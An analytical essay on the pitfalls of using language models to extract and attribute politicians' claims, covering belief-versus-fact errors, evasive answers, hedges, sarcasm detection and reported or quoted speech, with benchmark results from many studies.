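The published version of the study covered 24 models and 13,000 questions. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models released from May 2024 onwards were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one when the user expressed it in the first person. They tended to correct the user instead. For third-person beliefs, such as "Mary believes that X", the drop was 1.6%. Dolan (2025), in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth*, reports that the newer models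 were 95% accurate on false beliefs in the third person and 62.6% accurate in the first.

An accountability tool asks about someone other than the user, which should help, but the transcript still contains "I believe". *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) tested 18 phrases on ten open models and found that the wording affects accuracy. After "I vaguely remember", accuracy was 50 percentage points lower for false claims than for true ones, and after "I believe" it was 28 points lower. After "I seriously doubt", it was 14 points higher for false claims.

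The models were mostly judging whether a claim was true instead of whether the speaker believed it. They got 25.1% of the false-belief questions right when they checked the claim's truth in their written reasoning, and 75.8% when they didn't. For four common phrases, including "I believe" and "I think", telling the models not to fact-check raised accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7%, while telling them to fact-check lowered it to 37.2%.

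Nguyen and Salim used single questions and no closed models, so the size of the effect in a current commercial tool is unknown. An easy remedy is to extract claims in one request, with an instruction not to judge them, and check their truth in another. Without that separation, the model is most likely to drop or correct a politician's statement when the statement is false, which is when an accurate record matters most for accountability.

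### Finding an answer where there wasn't one

A model extracting claims can also attribute a commitment to a speaker who avoided making one. *SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) describes CLARITY, a competition to build software that recognises evasive answers. The paper cites earlier research in which politicians explicitly answered only 39 to 46% of questions in television interviews, compared with 70 to 89% for other people.

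CLARITY sorts answers into three classes of clarity and nine finer types. These invented answers all respond to the question "How much did the city overpay for road repairs?"

| Class | Type | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clear reply | Explicit | "Two million." |
| Ambivalent | Implicit | "Enough to have built the new library." |
| Ambivalent | General | "More than anyone would like." |
| Ambivalent | Partial | "One firm alone overcharged us by half a million." |
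| Ambivalent | Deflection | "Costs matter, but the real scandal is the state of the roads." |
| Ambivalent | Dodging | "I'm proud of this council's record." |
| Clear non-reply | Declining to answer | "I won't discuss that during the audit." |
| Clear non-reply | Claiming ignorance | "I don't know." |
| Clear non-reply | Asking for clarification | "Do you mean this year?" |

The question assumes that the city overpaid. Someone who dodges it neither accepts nor rejects that assumption, but a model that combines the question and answer may record an admission of overpayment. The implicit answer does give a figure to anyone who knows what the library cost, so a tool that recorded nothing would miss a real claim.

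The main dataset has 3,445 questions and answers from 287 interviews with four US presidents between 2006 and 2023. Annotators almost always agreed on whether an answer was a clear reply or a clear non-reply (agreement score 0.97), but they agreed less when distinguishing either from an ambivalent answer (0.65 to 0.71). Agreement across all nine answer types was only 0.48. *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) reports that ambivalent answers are also the most common, making up 59% of the training data.

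Thomas and colleagues scored 237 new answers using macro-F1, which gives each class equal weight however rare it is:

macro-F1 = (1/k) Σ F1_c

Here k is the number of classes and F1_c is the F1 score for class c. The best of 41 systems scored 0.89 on the three classes. It used a series of prompts to predict the finer type, then looked up the corresponding class. On the nine types, the same system scored 0.68, which only matched the organisers' baseline, and the runner-up scored 0.61. These scores are generous because a system got credit for matching any annotator's label, even when the annotators disagreed.

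A tool with a simple prompt would do worse. *KCLarity at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 without any examples scored 0.74 on the three classes and 0.50 on the nine. For false records, the important error is labelling an evasion as a clear reply. *CSE-UOI at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) reports that, on 308 development examples, annotators gave a different label to 28% of the answers that the third-placed system labelled as clear replies.

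Results may differ outside presidential interviews. *PolERo* (2026) adds 3,574 labelled items in Romanian, but councils and parliaments have their own ways of avoiding a question. CLARITY also uses only text, which leaves out pauses and changes of tone. And a tool that publishes "Adams dodged the question" makes a new claim about Adams, on a point where trained annotators often disagree. Thomas and colleagues warn against treating such labels as "stand-alone evidence about political actors". It is safer to publish the question and answer in full and record no position.

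### Does recording hedges reward vagueness?

Politicians often use vague language to avoid accountability and commitment, and Thomas and colleagues cite decades of research that treats this evasion as deliberate. A critic could therefore object that recording hedges faithfully rewards evasive speakers. If Baker says "we overpaid" and is wrong, Baker's score falls, while Adams, who hedges every claim with phrases like "we may have overpaid", never loses a point.

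Dropping the hedges would be a poor solution because the tool would publish assertions that Adams never made. Politicians would also gain nothing by admitting uncertainty, since "may have overpaid" and "overpaid" would produce the same record.

A better reply is that the tool should publish the hedge and judge it separately. For predictions with stated probabilities, forecasters already do this with the Brier score:

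Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so a lower score is better. Suppose three politicians each make many predictions, and 80% of each one's predictions come true. One always says "certainly" (p = 1) and scores 0.20. Another always says "it could go either way" (p = 0.5) and scores 0.25. The third always says "80% likely" (p = 0.8) and scores 0.16. In this example, vagueness scores worse than overconfidence, and the hedge that matches the politician's record scores best.

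However, few politicians give percentages, and converting their words into numbers again requires interpretation. "Probably" might mean 60% or 90%, and "may" could mean almost anything. The low agreement among Belem and colleagues' annotators suggests that people would often disagree about the conversion. A Brier score is therefore reasonable for someone who makes many predictions with explicit odds, but not for a typical council member.

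A fact-checker can compare the strength of a single hedged claim with the evidence available when the speaker made it. If a published audit had already ruled out any overpayment, Adams's statement that "we may have overpaid" was misleading despite the hedge. If Adams had already signed a report confirming the overpayment, "may" concealed what Adams knew. Either way, Adams is accountable for how strongly Adams worded the claim. This comparison takes more work than a true-or-false verdict, and often the evidence won't settle whether the wording was justified.

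Conditional statements need different treatment because a tool may have to wait before judging them. *AgentMemGate* (2026) describes a similar problem in AI assistants that store a user's plan to move to Seattle as the user's current address. A simple extractor stored plans as facts in 87.5% of cases. Holding each plan back until the user confirmed it reduced this to zero. An accountability tool could publish Adams's full conditional statement immediately but wait to judge it until someone establishes whether the audit is right. Adams's statement doesn't become false if the audit turns out to be wrong.

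The objection is stronger against a combined score than against the record. A score that leaves out hedged claims will make anyone who hedges everything look better than they should, so the tool should show how many claims it left unscored. That number also needs careful interpretation, because a finance chair who faces hard questions about unfinished audits has more honest reasons to hedge than a backbencher who faces no such questions.

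## Sarcasm, jokes and rhetorical questions

Unlike speakers who hedge, sarcastic speakers don't commit to the literal content of their words at all, though they usually stand behind something the words don't state. The same goes for several other kinds of speech:

| Form | Invented remark | Literal reading | What the speaker stands behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | "Wonderful, another consultant." | The speaker is pleased. | Hiring another consultant is a bad idea. |
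| Rhetorical question | "Who would drink that water?" | The speaker wants a name. | Nobody would drink it. |
| Hyperbole | "We've waited a hundred years for this audit." | The wait has lasted a century. | The audit is very late. |
| Hypothetical role-play | "I'm the contractor. Nobody checks my bills, so I double them." | The speaker is a dishonest contractor. | Unchecked bills invite overcharging. |

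*Sarcasm* is irony that criticises or mocks. *Creating and Characterizing a Diverse Corpus of Sarcasm in Dialogue* (2017) says that a *rhetorical question* "implies a humorous or critical assertion". *Hyperbole* exaggerates reality to convey a non-literal meaning. In *hypothetical role-play*, a speaker talks as someone else might in order to make a point. Hyperbole can be hard to tell from a literal assertion, since a member who says "we waste half the budget" might be exaggerating or might mean half.

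A tool that discarded all ironic remarks would lose sincere claims, because often only part of a sentence is ironic. *Pretence and Echo* (Popa-Wyatt, 2014) discusses a speaker who says that the man "who rescued this city from ruin" is planning to run for mayor. The speaker mocks the idea that the man rescued the city but sincerely reports that he plans to run.

### What Baker's line commits Baker to

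After Adams said the city may have overpaid, Baker said, "Oh, brilliant. Let's just stop treating the water." Two accounts of irony differ on what Baker meant.

In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher H. P. Grice imagines a man whose friend, X, has betrayed his secret to a business rival. The man says, "X is a fine friend." His listeners know about the betrayal, so they can tell he doesn't believe this, and they know he realizes they can tell. Unless the remark is pointless, he must mean something else, most obviously that X is not a fine friend.

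This works for "Oh, brilliant", which becomes "that is not brilliant". It works less well for the rest of Baker's line. Baker presumably believes the opposite of the proposal, "let's keep treating the water", but nobody had suggested stopping. Popa-Wyatt notes more generally that questions, orders and requests aren't true or false, so they have no straightforward opposite for a listener to infer.

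Sperber and Wilson (1998) argue in *Irony and relevance* that an ironic speaker echoes a thought to show disapproval or mockery of it. The thought can belong to a particular person, or it can be a general hope or standard. Someone who says "It's lovely weather" in a downpour is echoing the common hope for good weather. On this account, Baker is echoing and exaggerating someone's view, perhaps that the city should recover the two million by cutting services. Baker is committed to the claim that this view is foolish.

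In Popa-Wyatt's account, which combines echo with pretence, the speaker pretends to hold one view in order to mock another that someone holds or might hold. The account fits Baker well, since Baker pretends to make a proposal that nobody supports. It also helps explain role-play.

Under all three accounts, Baker did not propose to stop treating the water, but the accounts suggest different replacements for the false record. Grice's supports "Baker wants to keep treating the water", while Sperber and Wilson's echo account supports "Baker mocked the idea of cutting services". The echo account explains the line better, but it could lead a tool to make a new misattribution. If the record says that Baker mocked *Adams's* plan to cut services, it credits Adams with a plan that Adams never mentioned. A tool should name the target of sarcasm only if it can point to the turn in which that person expressed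 the view.

Sperber and Wilson also expect borderline cases, because attitudes vary by degree. In Shakespeare's *Julius Caesar*, Mark Antony keeps repeating that Brutus is an honourable man, more ironically each time, and no single repetition marks the point where he stops being sincere. A tool also can't detect sarcasm just by checking whether the speaker believes the sentence. A mother who looks at a messy bedroom and says "I love children who keep their rooms clean" is being sarcastic, even though she probably does love such children.

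### What a transcript leaves out

In *What Do Prosody and Text Convey?*, Yadavalli, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) estimated how much the sound of a sentence reveals about sarcasm compared with its words. They trained classifiers on 690 clips from television comedies, half of them sarcastic, and calculated:

information = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about whether a clip is sarcastic, which is one bit when half the clips are sarcastic. H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains after a classifier receives X, either the text or the audio. The audio reduced the uncertainty by about 0.22 bits and the text by only about 0.02, so most of it remained in both cases.

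The gap is probably smaller for a current model reading a whole debate. Yadavalli and colleagues used single sentences without context, and their text classifiers were versions of GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

A transcript can also fail to show that a remark is a question. In speech, only the rising pitch marks "You're leaving already?" as a question. If a speech recognizer ends "We're paying them twice?" with a full stop, the question becomes an accusation.

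A plain transcript also omits a pause before "brilliant", laughter in the chamber and a roll of the eyes. It may include the remark that Baker was mocking, but a tool that extracts claims sentence by sentence separates that remark from Baker's reply. This matters especially if the echo account is right. Jorgensen, Miller and Sperber (1984) pointed out in *Test of the Mention Theory of Irony* that an echo requires earlier material for the speaker to refer to, while saying the opposite of what one means does not.

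### Tests with text, sound and video

The 690 clips come from MUStARD, a dataset drawn mainly from *Friends* and *The Big Bang Theory*. Castro, Hazarika and colleagues (2019) built it and tested a simple classifier on it in *Towards Multimodal Sarcasm Detection (An Obviously Perfect Paper)*. In *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models on Spoken Sarcasm Detection*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that accepts text, sound and video, on an enlarged version of MUStARD and on Chinese stand-up comedy. The table gives F1 scores averaged over sarcastic and sincere clips. Random guessing scores about 50.

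| Test | Text | Audio | Text and audio | Text, audio and video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 classifier, familiar speakers | 64.6 | 64.6 | 66.2 | 71.5 |
| 2019 classifier, new speakers | 59.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, English sitcoms | 53.9 | 58.6 | 61.8 | 62.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, Chinese stand-up | 58.4 | 56.3 | 54.8 | 56.3 |

The 2019 classifier did better when its training data included the characters it was tested on, partly because it had learned which of them tend to be sarcastic. That shortcut would be harmful in an accountability tool. If Baker is often sarcastic, the tool would start to label Baker's sincere statements as sarcastic.

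Further training on sarcasm raised Qwen2.5-Omni's scores to 70.1 in English and 80.3 in Chinese. Without that training, adding audio to the text helped in English but hurt in Chinese. On the 181 English test clips, audio helped the model detect 23 cases of sarcasm it had missed, but also produced 11 new false positives, in which it labeled sincere remarks as sarcastic. On the 406 Chinese clips, the model detected 34 missed cases and produced 43 new false positives.

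Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hear What They Expect*, found much the same with the newer Qwen3-Omni. For every 100 English clips, adding audio produced 9.8 more false alarms and 7.5 fewer misses. Total errors rose, but the F1 score for sarcasm improved by 2.7 points because it doesn't count correctly recognised sincere remarks. A developer who looked only at F1 would think the tool had become more accurate.

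To find out what the models were reacting to, Chen and colleagues took sincere clips that the models had judged correctly, raised the pitch by 8.8% and lengthened the pauses. In English, the two Qwen models called 34 to 61% of the altered clips sarcastic. The rate was highest when the model received the transcript with audio filtered to remove the words. Real sarcasm in the English clips tended to have a lower pitch, so the models were responding to a stereotype of expressive speech. The same changes misled Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview less often, in 5 to 17% of cases across both languages. Models might dismiss more sincere statements as jokes when a politician has a high voice and irregular pauses, though nobody appears to have tested this.

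In other conditions, models mostly rely on the words. *CLASH* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often Qwen3-Omni gives a sarcastic clip a higher sarcasm score than a sincere one (AUROC, where guessing gives 0.5). The AUROC was 0.78 on MUStARD, which is in English, and 0.73 on Mandarin conversations. When the researchers flattened the pitch and loudness but kept the words clear, it was still 0.67 and 0.69. When they kept the intonation but blurred the words, the model labelled every clip sincere. Adding the preceding dialogue raised the Mandarin AUROC to 0.77 but barely changed the English one.

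Together with Yadavalli and colleagues' results, this suggests that recordings contain useful evidence of sarcasm that general-purpose models don't yet use well. A tool given audio as well as text may therefore still miss Baker's tone. None of these tests included the leading models of late 2026, which may do better.

Rhetorical questions have had less attention. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to tell rhetorical questions from genuine ones, using language models' internal representations of social media posts. On a different dataset, the classifiers' AUROC was about 0.7 to 0.8. A claim-extraction tool would still have to work out what a rhetorical question implied, even if it could identify every one.

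No published test appears to measure how well software detects sarcasm in parliamentary or debate speech. *Analysis of Speeches in Indian Parliamentary Debates* (2018) mentions sarcasm as one reason standard language software struggles with parliamentary records, but does not measure the problem. All the audio-visual datasets in *A Survey of Multimodal Sarcasm Detection* (2024) come from sitcoms and other television shows. Sitcom actors perform for an audience expecting jokes, so detectors' scores on sitcom clips may overstate how well they would work in a chamber where members are more restrained. *ProSarc* (2026) describes an audio-only detector tested on some spontaneous speech.

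### How far people agree

Castro and colleagues had two graduate students label the clips, with the video and the preceding dialogue available. On *The Big Bang Theory*, both students called 98% of the clips sincere, but their agreement score was only 0.15. The score is low because two people who label nearly every clip sincere will usually agree by chance. It implies that they agreed on fewer than one in ten of the clips that either thought sarcastic. After discussing 20 clips and labelling the set again, they reached 0.23. On the other shows, they reached 0.59. *A Multimodal Corpus for Emotion Recognition in Sarcasm* (2022) gives 0.595 for the labellers of the enlarged dataset.

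Some of a model's apparent errors are therefore readings a reasonable viewer might share. A near-perfect score would partly mean that the model had learned one team's labelling habits. *Sarc7* (2025), which sorts the MUStARD clips into seven types of sarcasm, found that trained labellers had most trouble with brooding, deadpan and polite sarcasm. The last two are probably common in legislatures with rules of courtesy.

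### Two opposite errors

If a tool takes Baker's sarcasm literally, it publishes a dangerous proposal that Baker never made. But Chen might say, "We should stop treating the water. The chemicals are poisoning us," and mean it. A model may classify this as a joke because it sounds absurd, and voters would lose an accurate record of an extreme position. Absurdity is weak evidence of sarcasm, which depends on whether the speaker believes the statement and whether the audience can tell.

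Using a sarcasm detector as an automatic filter would make the error about Chen common, because most speech is sincere. Castro and colleagues searched for sarcastic scenes, yet only 345 of the 6,365 clips they labelled, about 5%, were sarcastic. The share of sarcasm flags that are correct is:

precision = s·p / (s·p + f·(1 − p))

A sarcasm detector's flags are less likely to be correct when sarcasm is rare. Suppose a detector catches 70% of sarcastic remarks and wrongly flags 30% of sincere ones. On a test set that is half sarcastic, 70% of its flags would be correct. In a council where 5% of remarks are sarcastic, 1,000 remarks would produce 35 correct flags and 285 false ones, so only about 11% would be correct. The detector would also miss 15 sarcastic remarks.

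A flag from such a detector is a reason to have a person check the recording, not to delete the claim. The reviewer can look at what came before, how colleagues responded, whether the speaker had taken the same position elsewhere and whether anyone moved a motion. If Baker had seriously proposed to stop treating the water, someone would probably have objected. If the evidence doesn't show whether a remark was serious, the tool should publish the exchange without a position, as it would for an evasive answer, because saying that Chen was joking requires as much support as saying that Chen made the proposal.

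### When a politician says it was sarcasm

Suppose a clip of Baker's remark spreads on Monday, and on Friday Baker says it was sarcastic. Researchers sometimes accept ordinary writers' word about whether they were being sarcastic. In *iSarcasm* (2019), people labeled their own tweets, explained why the sarcastic ones were sarcastic, and rephrased those sincerely. A linguist then excluded any tweet whose explanation was unclear or unjustified. The tweet writers had little reason to lie, but a politician facing criticism has an obvious reason to do so.

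Grice's account suggests a better test. For irony to work, the speaker's disbelief must be "perfectly obvious" to the audience when the speaker makes the remark. A tool can look for signs of that in Monday's recording, and nothing Baker says on Friday can add them. (Defamation law has its own approach to obvious jokes.)

The test has limits, since people do make sarcastic remarks that nobody recognises. Audiences also differ. Colleagues in the room may have known Baker's views on water, while people who saw a ten-second clip did not. Some politicians may even want supporters to take a remark seriously and critics to be unable to prove that they meant it. What the record should show therefore depends on the evidence from Monday:

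| Evidence from Monday | What the record should show |
|---|---|
| The recording and the earlier remarks make the sarcasm clear. | No proposal by Baker. If the tool had published one, a dated correction of the tool's own error. |
| Either reading is plausible. | The full exchange, a link to the recording and Baker's later explanation, with no position extracted and no effect on Baker's score. |
| Baker argued for the idea at length or moved a motion. | The proposal, with Baker's later explanation beside it. |

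The tool should record Baker's explanation as a separate attributed claim, with its own date and source span. Replacing Monday's entry with Friday's explanation would let politicians edit their own records, but omitting it would hide evidence readers need to judge the remark.

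## Quoting a claim without endorsing it

Ironic speakers echo a view they reject, often without saying whose it is, but speakers who quote other people usually identify the source with words such as "she said" or "according to the auditor". A tool that drops those words will record the quoted claim as the speaker's own.

Parliamentary speeches offer many chances to make this error. *Overview of the GermEval 2023 Shared Task on Speaker Attribution* (Rehbein, Petersen-Frey and colleagues, 2023) describes 265 speeches from the German Bundestag in which annotators marked 7,706 expressions that introduce speech, thought or writing, about 29 per speech. Some presumably introduce the speaker's own thoughts, but speakers also cite other people's views, to support an argument or to attack those views.

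### Use, mention and reported speech

A person who says "The loan was illegal" *uses* the word "illegal" to describe the loan. A person who says "'Illegal' is a strong word" *mentions* it, because the remark is about the word. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) also count language that a speaker attributes to someone else as mention. In that broader sense, Chen uses the first four words of "People keep telling me the mayor took a bribe" and mentions the rest.

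A speaker who reports someone else's claim may endorse it, for example by adding "and they're right". Speakers can also raise a claim without asserting it, as in the question "Did the mayor take a bribe?" An extraction tool therefore has to determine both whose claim it is and whether the speaker accepts it.

Speakers can report other people's words as *direct speech* (a quotation), *indirect speech* (a paraphrase) or *partially direct speech*, which puts a quoted fragment inside a paraphrase, as in "The auditor called the missing invoices 'an embarrassment'."

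Listeners can't hear quotation marks. If Chen says "The auditor said I made a mistake", "I" refers to the auditor if Chen is quoting directly, but to Chen if Chen is paraphrasing. The speech recognizer's punctuation determines which meaning appears in the transcript, and a tool that reads only the transcript can't be used to check whether that punctuation is right.

Reported speech can also continue past the sentence that introduces it. Suppose Chen says, "People keep telling me the mayor took a bribe. It was fifty thousand, in cash." In the second sentence, Chen may be passing on what people say or asserting the amount as fact. German speakers can mark such a sentence as reported by putting its verb in the subjunctive, and Rehbein and colleagues describe a rule-based program that looks for these sentences next to quotations. English verbs don't mark reported speech this way, so a tool should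 leave the source of the second sentence undecided unless something else in the speech makes it clear.

### A source and a commitment at each level

A *nested source* is a person or body whose view someone else reports. *Zero-Shot Belief* (Murzaku and Rambow, 2025) gives the example "Trurit Inc. said it is phasing out legacy routers." The writer states as fact that the company said this, but takes no position on whether the company is phasing out the routers. The company, the nested source, presents the phase-out as true. The phase-out therefore needs two labels, "unknown" for the writer and "true" for the company.

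Chen's full remark was "People keep telling me the mayor took a bribe. I've seen no evidence of that." A correct record of it has four lines:

| Source | Proposition | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Chen | People keep telling Chen that the mayor took a bribe. | Asserted |
| Unnamed people, according to Chen | The mayor took a bribe. | Asserted |
| Chen | The mayor took a bribe. | None |
| Chen | Chen has seen no evidence that the mayor took a bribe. | Asserted |

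A tool that stores one speaker and one proposition can't record this. It is likely to keep the most prominent name and the most newsworthy proposition, which produces "Chen said the mayor took a bribe". "Chen denied that the mayor took a bribe" would also be false, because saying you have seen no evidence of a bribe is not the same as saying there wasn't one.

If Chen says "Adams told me the loan was illegal", a tool can record that Chen said this, but it shouldn't add the claim to Adams's own record. Chen may have misheard Adams, exaggerated or made it up. Politicians often describe their opponents' positions uncharitably, so a tool that attributed every secondhand claim to its supposed original speaker would fill people's records with their opponents' versions of what they think. If Adams made the remark in public, the tool should find a recording of it and use that instead.

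### What would settle endorsement

These invented remarks all contain or respond to a claim that may not be the speaker's own:

| Case | Remark | Speaker's stance on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Quoting to rebut | "The mayor's leaflet says crime has halved. It hasn't." | Rejects it |
| Quoting with approval | "As the auditor says, we overpaid." | Endorses it |
| Reading a letter aloud | "A resident writes, 'The mayor took a bribe. I saw the envelope.'" | Unclear |
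| A moderator's premise | "Given that the city overpaid, will you resign?" | Takes it for granted, perhaps only for the question |
| Unnamed sources | "People are saying the mayor took a bribe." | Unclear |
| Bare agreement | "Exactly." | Unclear, because the claim itself is unclear |

When a speaker quotes a claim to rebut it, an explicit rejection is enough to show that the speaker doesn't endorse it, as long as the tool checks what the speaker is rejecting. "They say the mayor took fifty thousand. That's wrong, it was twenty" rejects the amount but still asserts that the mayor took a bribe. Like a hedge, the rejection may come several minutes before or after the claim.

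A speaker's reporting words often show approval. "As the auditor says" and "the auditor pointed out" both present the claim as correct, while "the auditor said" doesn't show whether the speaker agrees. How the speaker uses the claim is better evidence. A speaker who says "The auditor says we overpaid, so we should sue the contractor" is relying on the auditor's finding to justify a lawsuit. *FactAppeal* (2025) describes a scheme for annotating news that separates factual claims backed by an appeal to a source from those made without one. An accountability tool could use a similar label when a member cites the auditor as an authority, to preserve both the endorsement and the source.

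When Chen reads a letter aloud, the tool first has to find where the reading starts and stops. If it misses the start, it may record that Chen saw the envelope, because the "I" in the letter appears to refer to Chen. If the council published the letter with the meeting papers, the text would show the boundaries. Whether Chen endorses the letter depends on what Chen says before and after reading it. "I agree with every word" is an endorsement, but "I promised to read this out" doesn't commit Chen to anything in the letter. A clerk who has to read out all correspondence endorses none of it, while a member who picks one letter out of fifty may agree with it or may only think that the complaint deserves an answer.

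A moderator who says "given that the city overpaid" presents the overpayment as fact, while one who says "your critics say the city overpaid" attributes the claim to the critics. But moderators often test a guest by arguing a position they don't hold. Evidence that a moderator endorses a claim should therefore come from outside the question, such as when the moderator states it in an introduction or defends it after the guest disputes it.

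### "People are saying"

A speaker who says "People are saying the mayor took a bribe" asserts only that some people say so, which is almost always true and almost impossible to disprove. The speaker can spread the accusation and, if challenged, reply that they only reported what others were saying. Gligorić and colleagues warn that people can hide their real intentions by mentioning a claim instead of asserting it.

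Chen's "I've seen no evidence of that" counts against endorsement because it gives listeners a reason to doubt the accusation. "I'm not saying it's true, but people are talking" gives them no such reason, though it still isn't an assertion that the mayor took a bribe. A tool can also check whether the speaker names anyone who made the accusation and what the speaker wants done about it. A speaker who concludes that the mayor must resign is treating the accusation as true, or at least as good enough to act on, while one who wants the council to hold an inquiry may not know whether it's true.

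"Chen insinuated that the mayor took a bribe" is a claim about Chen's intentions. Many people would make that claim, perhaps correctly, if Chen repeated the accusation at five meetings after an investigation had cleared the mayor. A tool can instead publish the dates of the five meetings, Chen's words at each and the date of the investigation's findings, and let readers draw their own conclusions.

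### A bare "Exactly"

Adams said "Exactly" over Chen's last words. Adams may have meant "I haven't seen any evidence either," "People keep telling me the same thing," or "The mayor did take a bribe." Or Adams may have been encouraging Chen to go on, without agreeing with any of it.

Precise timestamps would help. If Adams began to speak before Chen said "no", Adams was probably responding to Chen's previous sentence. Video might show that Adams was talking to Baker about something else. The best evidence would be a fuller statement, such as "Exactly, it's just gossip", or Adams's answer when asked what the word meant. Without any of these, a tool should publish the exchange and record no position for Adams.

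"Right" and "sure" cause the same trouble. "Hear, hear" is a clearer sign of approval, but after a ten-minute speech it doesn't show which claims the member approves of.

### How well software identifies sources

A 2023 competition used the Bundestag speeches that Rehbein and colleagues describe. Entrants had to find each expression that introduced speech, thought or writing, then label the source, the message and other details, such as the medium (for instance, a law that a member reads from). The winning system used a small language model trained for the task and had an F1 score of 82.8% for the expressions and details together. A system built on the larger Llama 2 scored 81.3%.

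Those scores are good for the time, considering that trained annotators didn't always agree. In the last batch of speeches, their labels for the details overlapped by 74%. They sometimes couldn't decide whether a speaker was reporting a claim or only naming a topic. "You have spoken of a 'democratic imposition'" might mean someone called a measure an imposition, or only that they discussed one.

The competition didn't cover whether speakers endorsed what they quoted. A second task used German news articles and included quotations inside other quotations, but no team entered it. The organisers' rule-based program scored 39.1%.

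Gligorić and colleagues tested something closer to endorsement. They gave models hateful or false statements, along with replies that mentioned those statements to rebut them, and asked whether each text used or mentioned the harmful language. GPT-4 mistook mention for use in 20.0% of replies to hate speech and 23.4% of replies to misinformation. The older GPT-3.5 made this mistake in only 8.1% of replies to misinformation, but it also misclassified 49.8% of the misinformation itself as mention.

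Quotation marks seemed to increase errors. When GPT-4 had to detect misinformation, it wrongly flagged 25.0% of the replies that contained them and 9.8% of the others. Gligorić and colleagues suggest that people quote more severe language word for word because the marks distance them from it. The models also did worse when the disagreement was subtle and better when replies contained words like "lies" or "fake".

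Gligorić and colleagues removed many of these errors by defining the distinction between use and mention for GPT-4, giving it examples and telling it to decide which applied before classifying the text. The share of replies it wrongly flagged fell from 10.2% to 4.2% for misinformation and from 8.9% to 1.6% for hate speech. It also detected slightly less real misinformation (89.6%, down from 92.0%). That trade is worth making in an accountability tool, because the errors it prevents would attribute a false accusation to the person rebutting it. But the replies in this test were all rebuttals, and quoted letters and rumours are probably harder, since the speaker may never state a view on them.

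### Nested sources remain difficult

Murzaku and Rambow asked seven language models to identify each event in a text, the source whose view of it the text gave, and how firmly that source presented it as true. An answer counted as correct only if all three parts were right. DeepSeek R1 did best with nested sources, whose views the writer reports, but its F1 score was 25.3%, compared with 77.6% for the writer's own views.

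The low score partly reflects strict marking. Of the 326 errors that Murzaku and Rambow classified, 150 concerned which words count as events, which matters little to an accountability tool. In another 123, the model named the wrong source, often the writer instead of the nested source, which is the same mistake as treating the accusation that people passed to Chen as Chen's own. In the remaining 53, the model chose the wrong degree of commitment, for example by treating a purchase as real or probable when someone had only offered to buy.

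All seven models are now old, and later work reports better results on easier tasks. In *Fast and Accurate Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts*, Michel, Attali and Epure (2026) identified the speaker of quotations in novels with 94.5% accuracy, but a novel's quotation marks usually show where each quotation starts and ends. In *Elite Polarization in European Parliamentary Speeches*, Iakovlev (2026) used language models to record how politicians speak about one another. Weaker models confused who was doing what to whom. Given a sentence in which the ruling party "suffocates" cities governed by the opposition, they attributed the harm to the opposition. According to Iakovlev, leading open models had largely overcome this by 2026. *Speaking of Language* (2026) still lists as open questions how well models distinguish mention from use and whether they are sensitive to quotation in which the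 speaker doesn't share the source's view.

### Claims from war reporting and the immigration debate

News reports of the war in Ukraine contain many conflicting statements by officials and soldiers, some nested inside others. In *From Text to Triples* (2026), Fadda, Motta and colleagues had six models extract these statements from 24 articles in which experts had marked 367 claims. Half the claims were direct quotations, 22% indirect and 28% partially direct. The models split sentences into separate claims, replaced pronouns with names, rewrote indirect speech as complete sentences and saved the original wording as evidence.

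| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.1 | 76.6% | 76.6% | 76.6% |
| Qwen3 (235B) | 71.5% | 71.9% | 71.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 67.3% | 75.8% | 71.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 59.1% | 82.0% | 68.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.8% | 55.6% | 62.3% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 43.1% | 40.8% | 41.9% |

DeepSeek extracted 86 claims that matched nothing on the experts' list and missed 86 that were on it. A claim attributed to the wrong person could count in both groups, but so could other errors, and Fadda and colleagues don't report misattribution separately. The scoring was also lenient, because software accepted a match if the names and wording were similar enough, and this method may not detect a missing "not".

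Each record has one agent, one utterance and a label for direct, indirect or partially direct speech. If a Ukrainian general says that Russian commanders claim to have taken a town, the record has no field for the commanders. A model could still include them by writing the whole nested sentence into the utterance. If it shortened the utterance to "Russia has taken the town", the general would appear to have announced the loss of the town.

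The same team's earlier study, *Integrating Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs to Capture Political Viewpoints* (Fadda, Motta and colleagues, 2025), has a similar limitation. It used GPT-4o to extract 766 claims about immigration from British news published in the summer of 2023. Each claim links an utterance to one actor, along with the article, outlet, date and topic. In one claim, the speaker mocks Labour and the Scottish National Party for calling themselves "nations of sanctuary". The record correctly assigns the whole passage to the speaker, but if a later step split it into smaller claims, the speaker could be recorded as endorsing the slogan.

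The study's best result, an F1 score of 91.7%, measures how well a model sorted claims into nine viewpoints, such as support for tighter entry rules, and doesn't measure attribution. The model scored slightly higher when it received the actor's party, offices and other background as well as the surrounding text (91.7% against 90.3%). Fadda and colleagues caution that this background can mislead a model when people depart from their usual positions.

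That risk is greater when a tool judges endorsement. A model with information that Chen opposes the mayor may infer that Chen believes the rumour. Iakovlev withheld speakers' names and parties because they might lead a model to infer hostility towards opponents. A tool could also withhold these details and require the model to identify the words in which the speaker accepts the claim. If the model finds none, the tool shouldn't record an endorsement.

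### Recording that someone repeated an allegation

A tool that recorded only endorsed claims would miss some important political behaviour. A council member could raise the bribery rumour at every meeting, always as something "people are saying", and the tool would never record it. The member chose the rumour, the occasion and the audience, and a listener may remember the accusation but forget its supposed source. Voters have good reason to want to know who keeps raising it.

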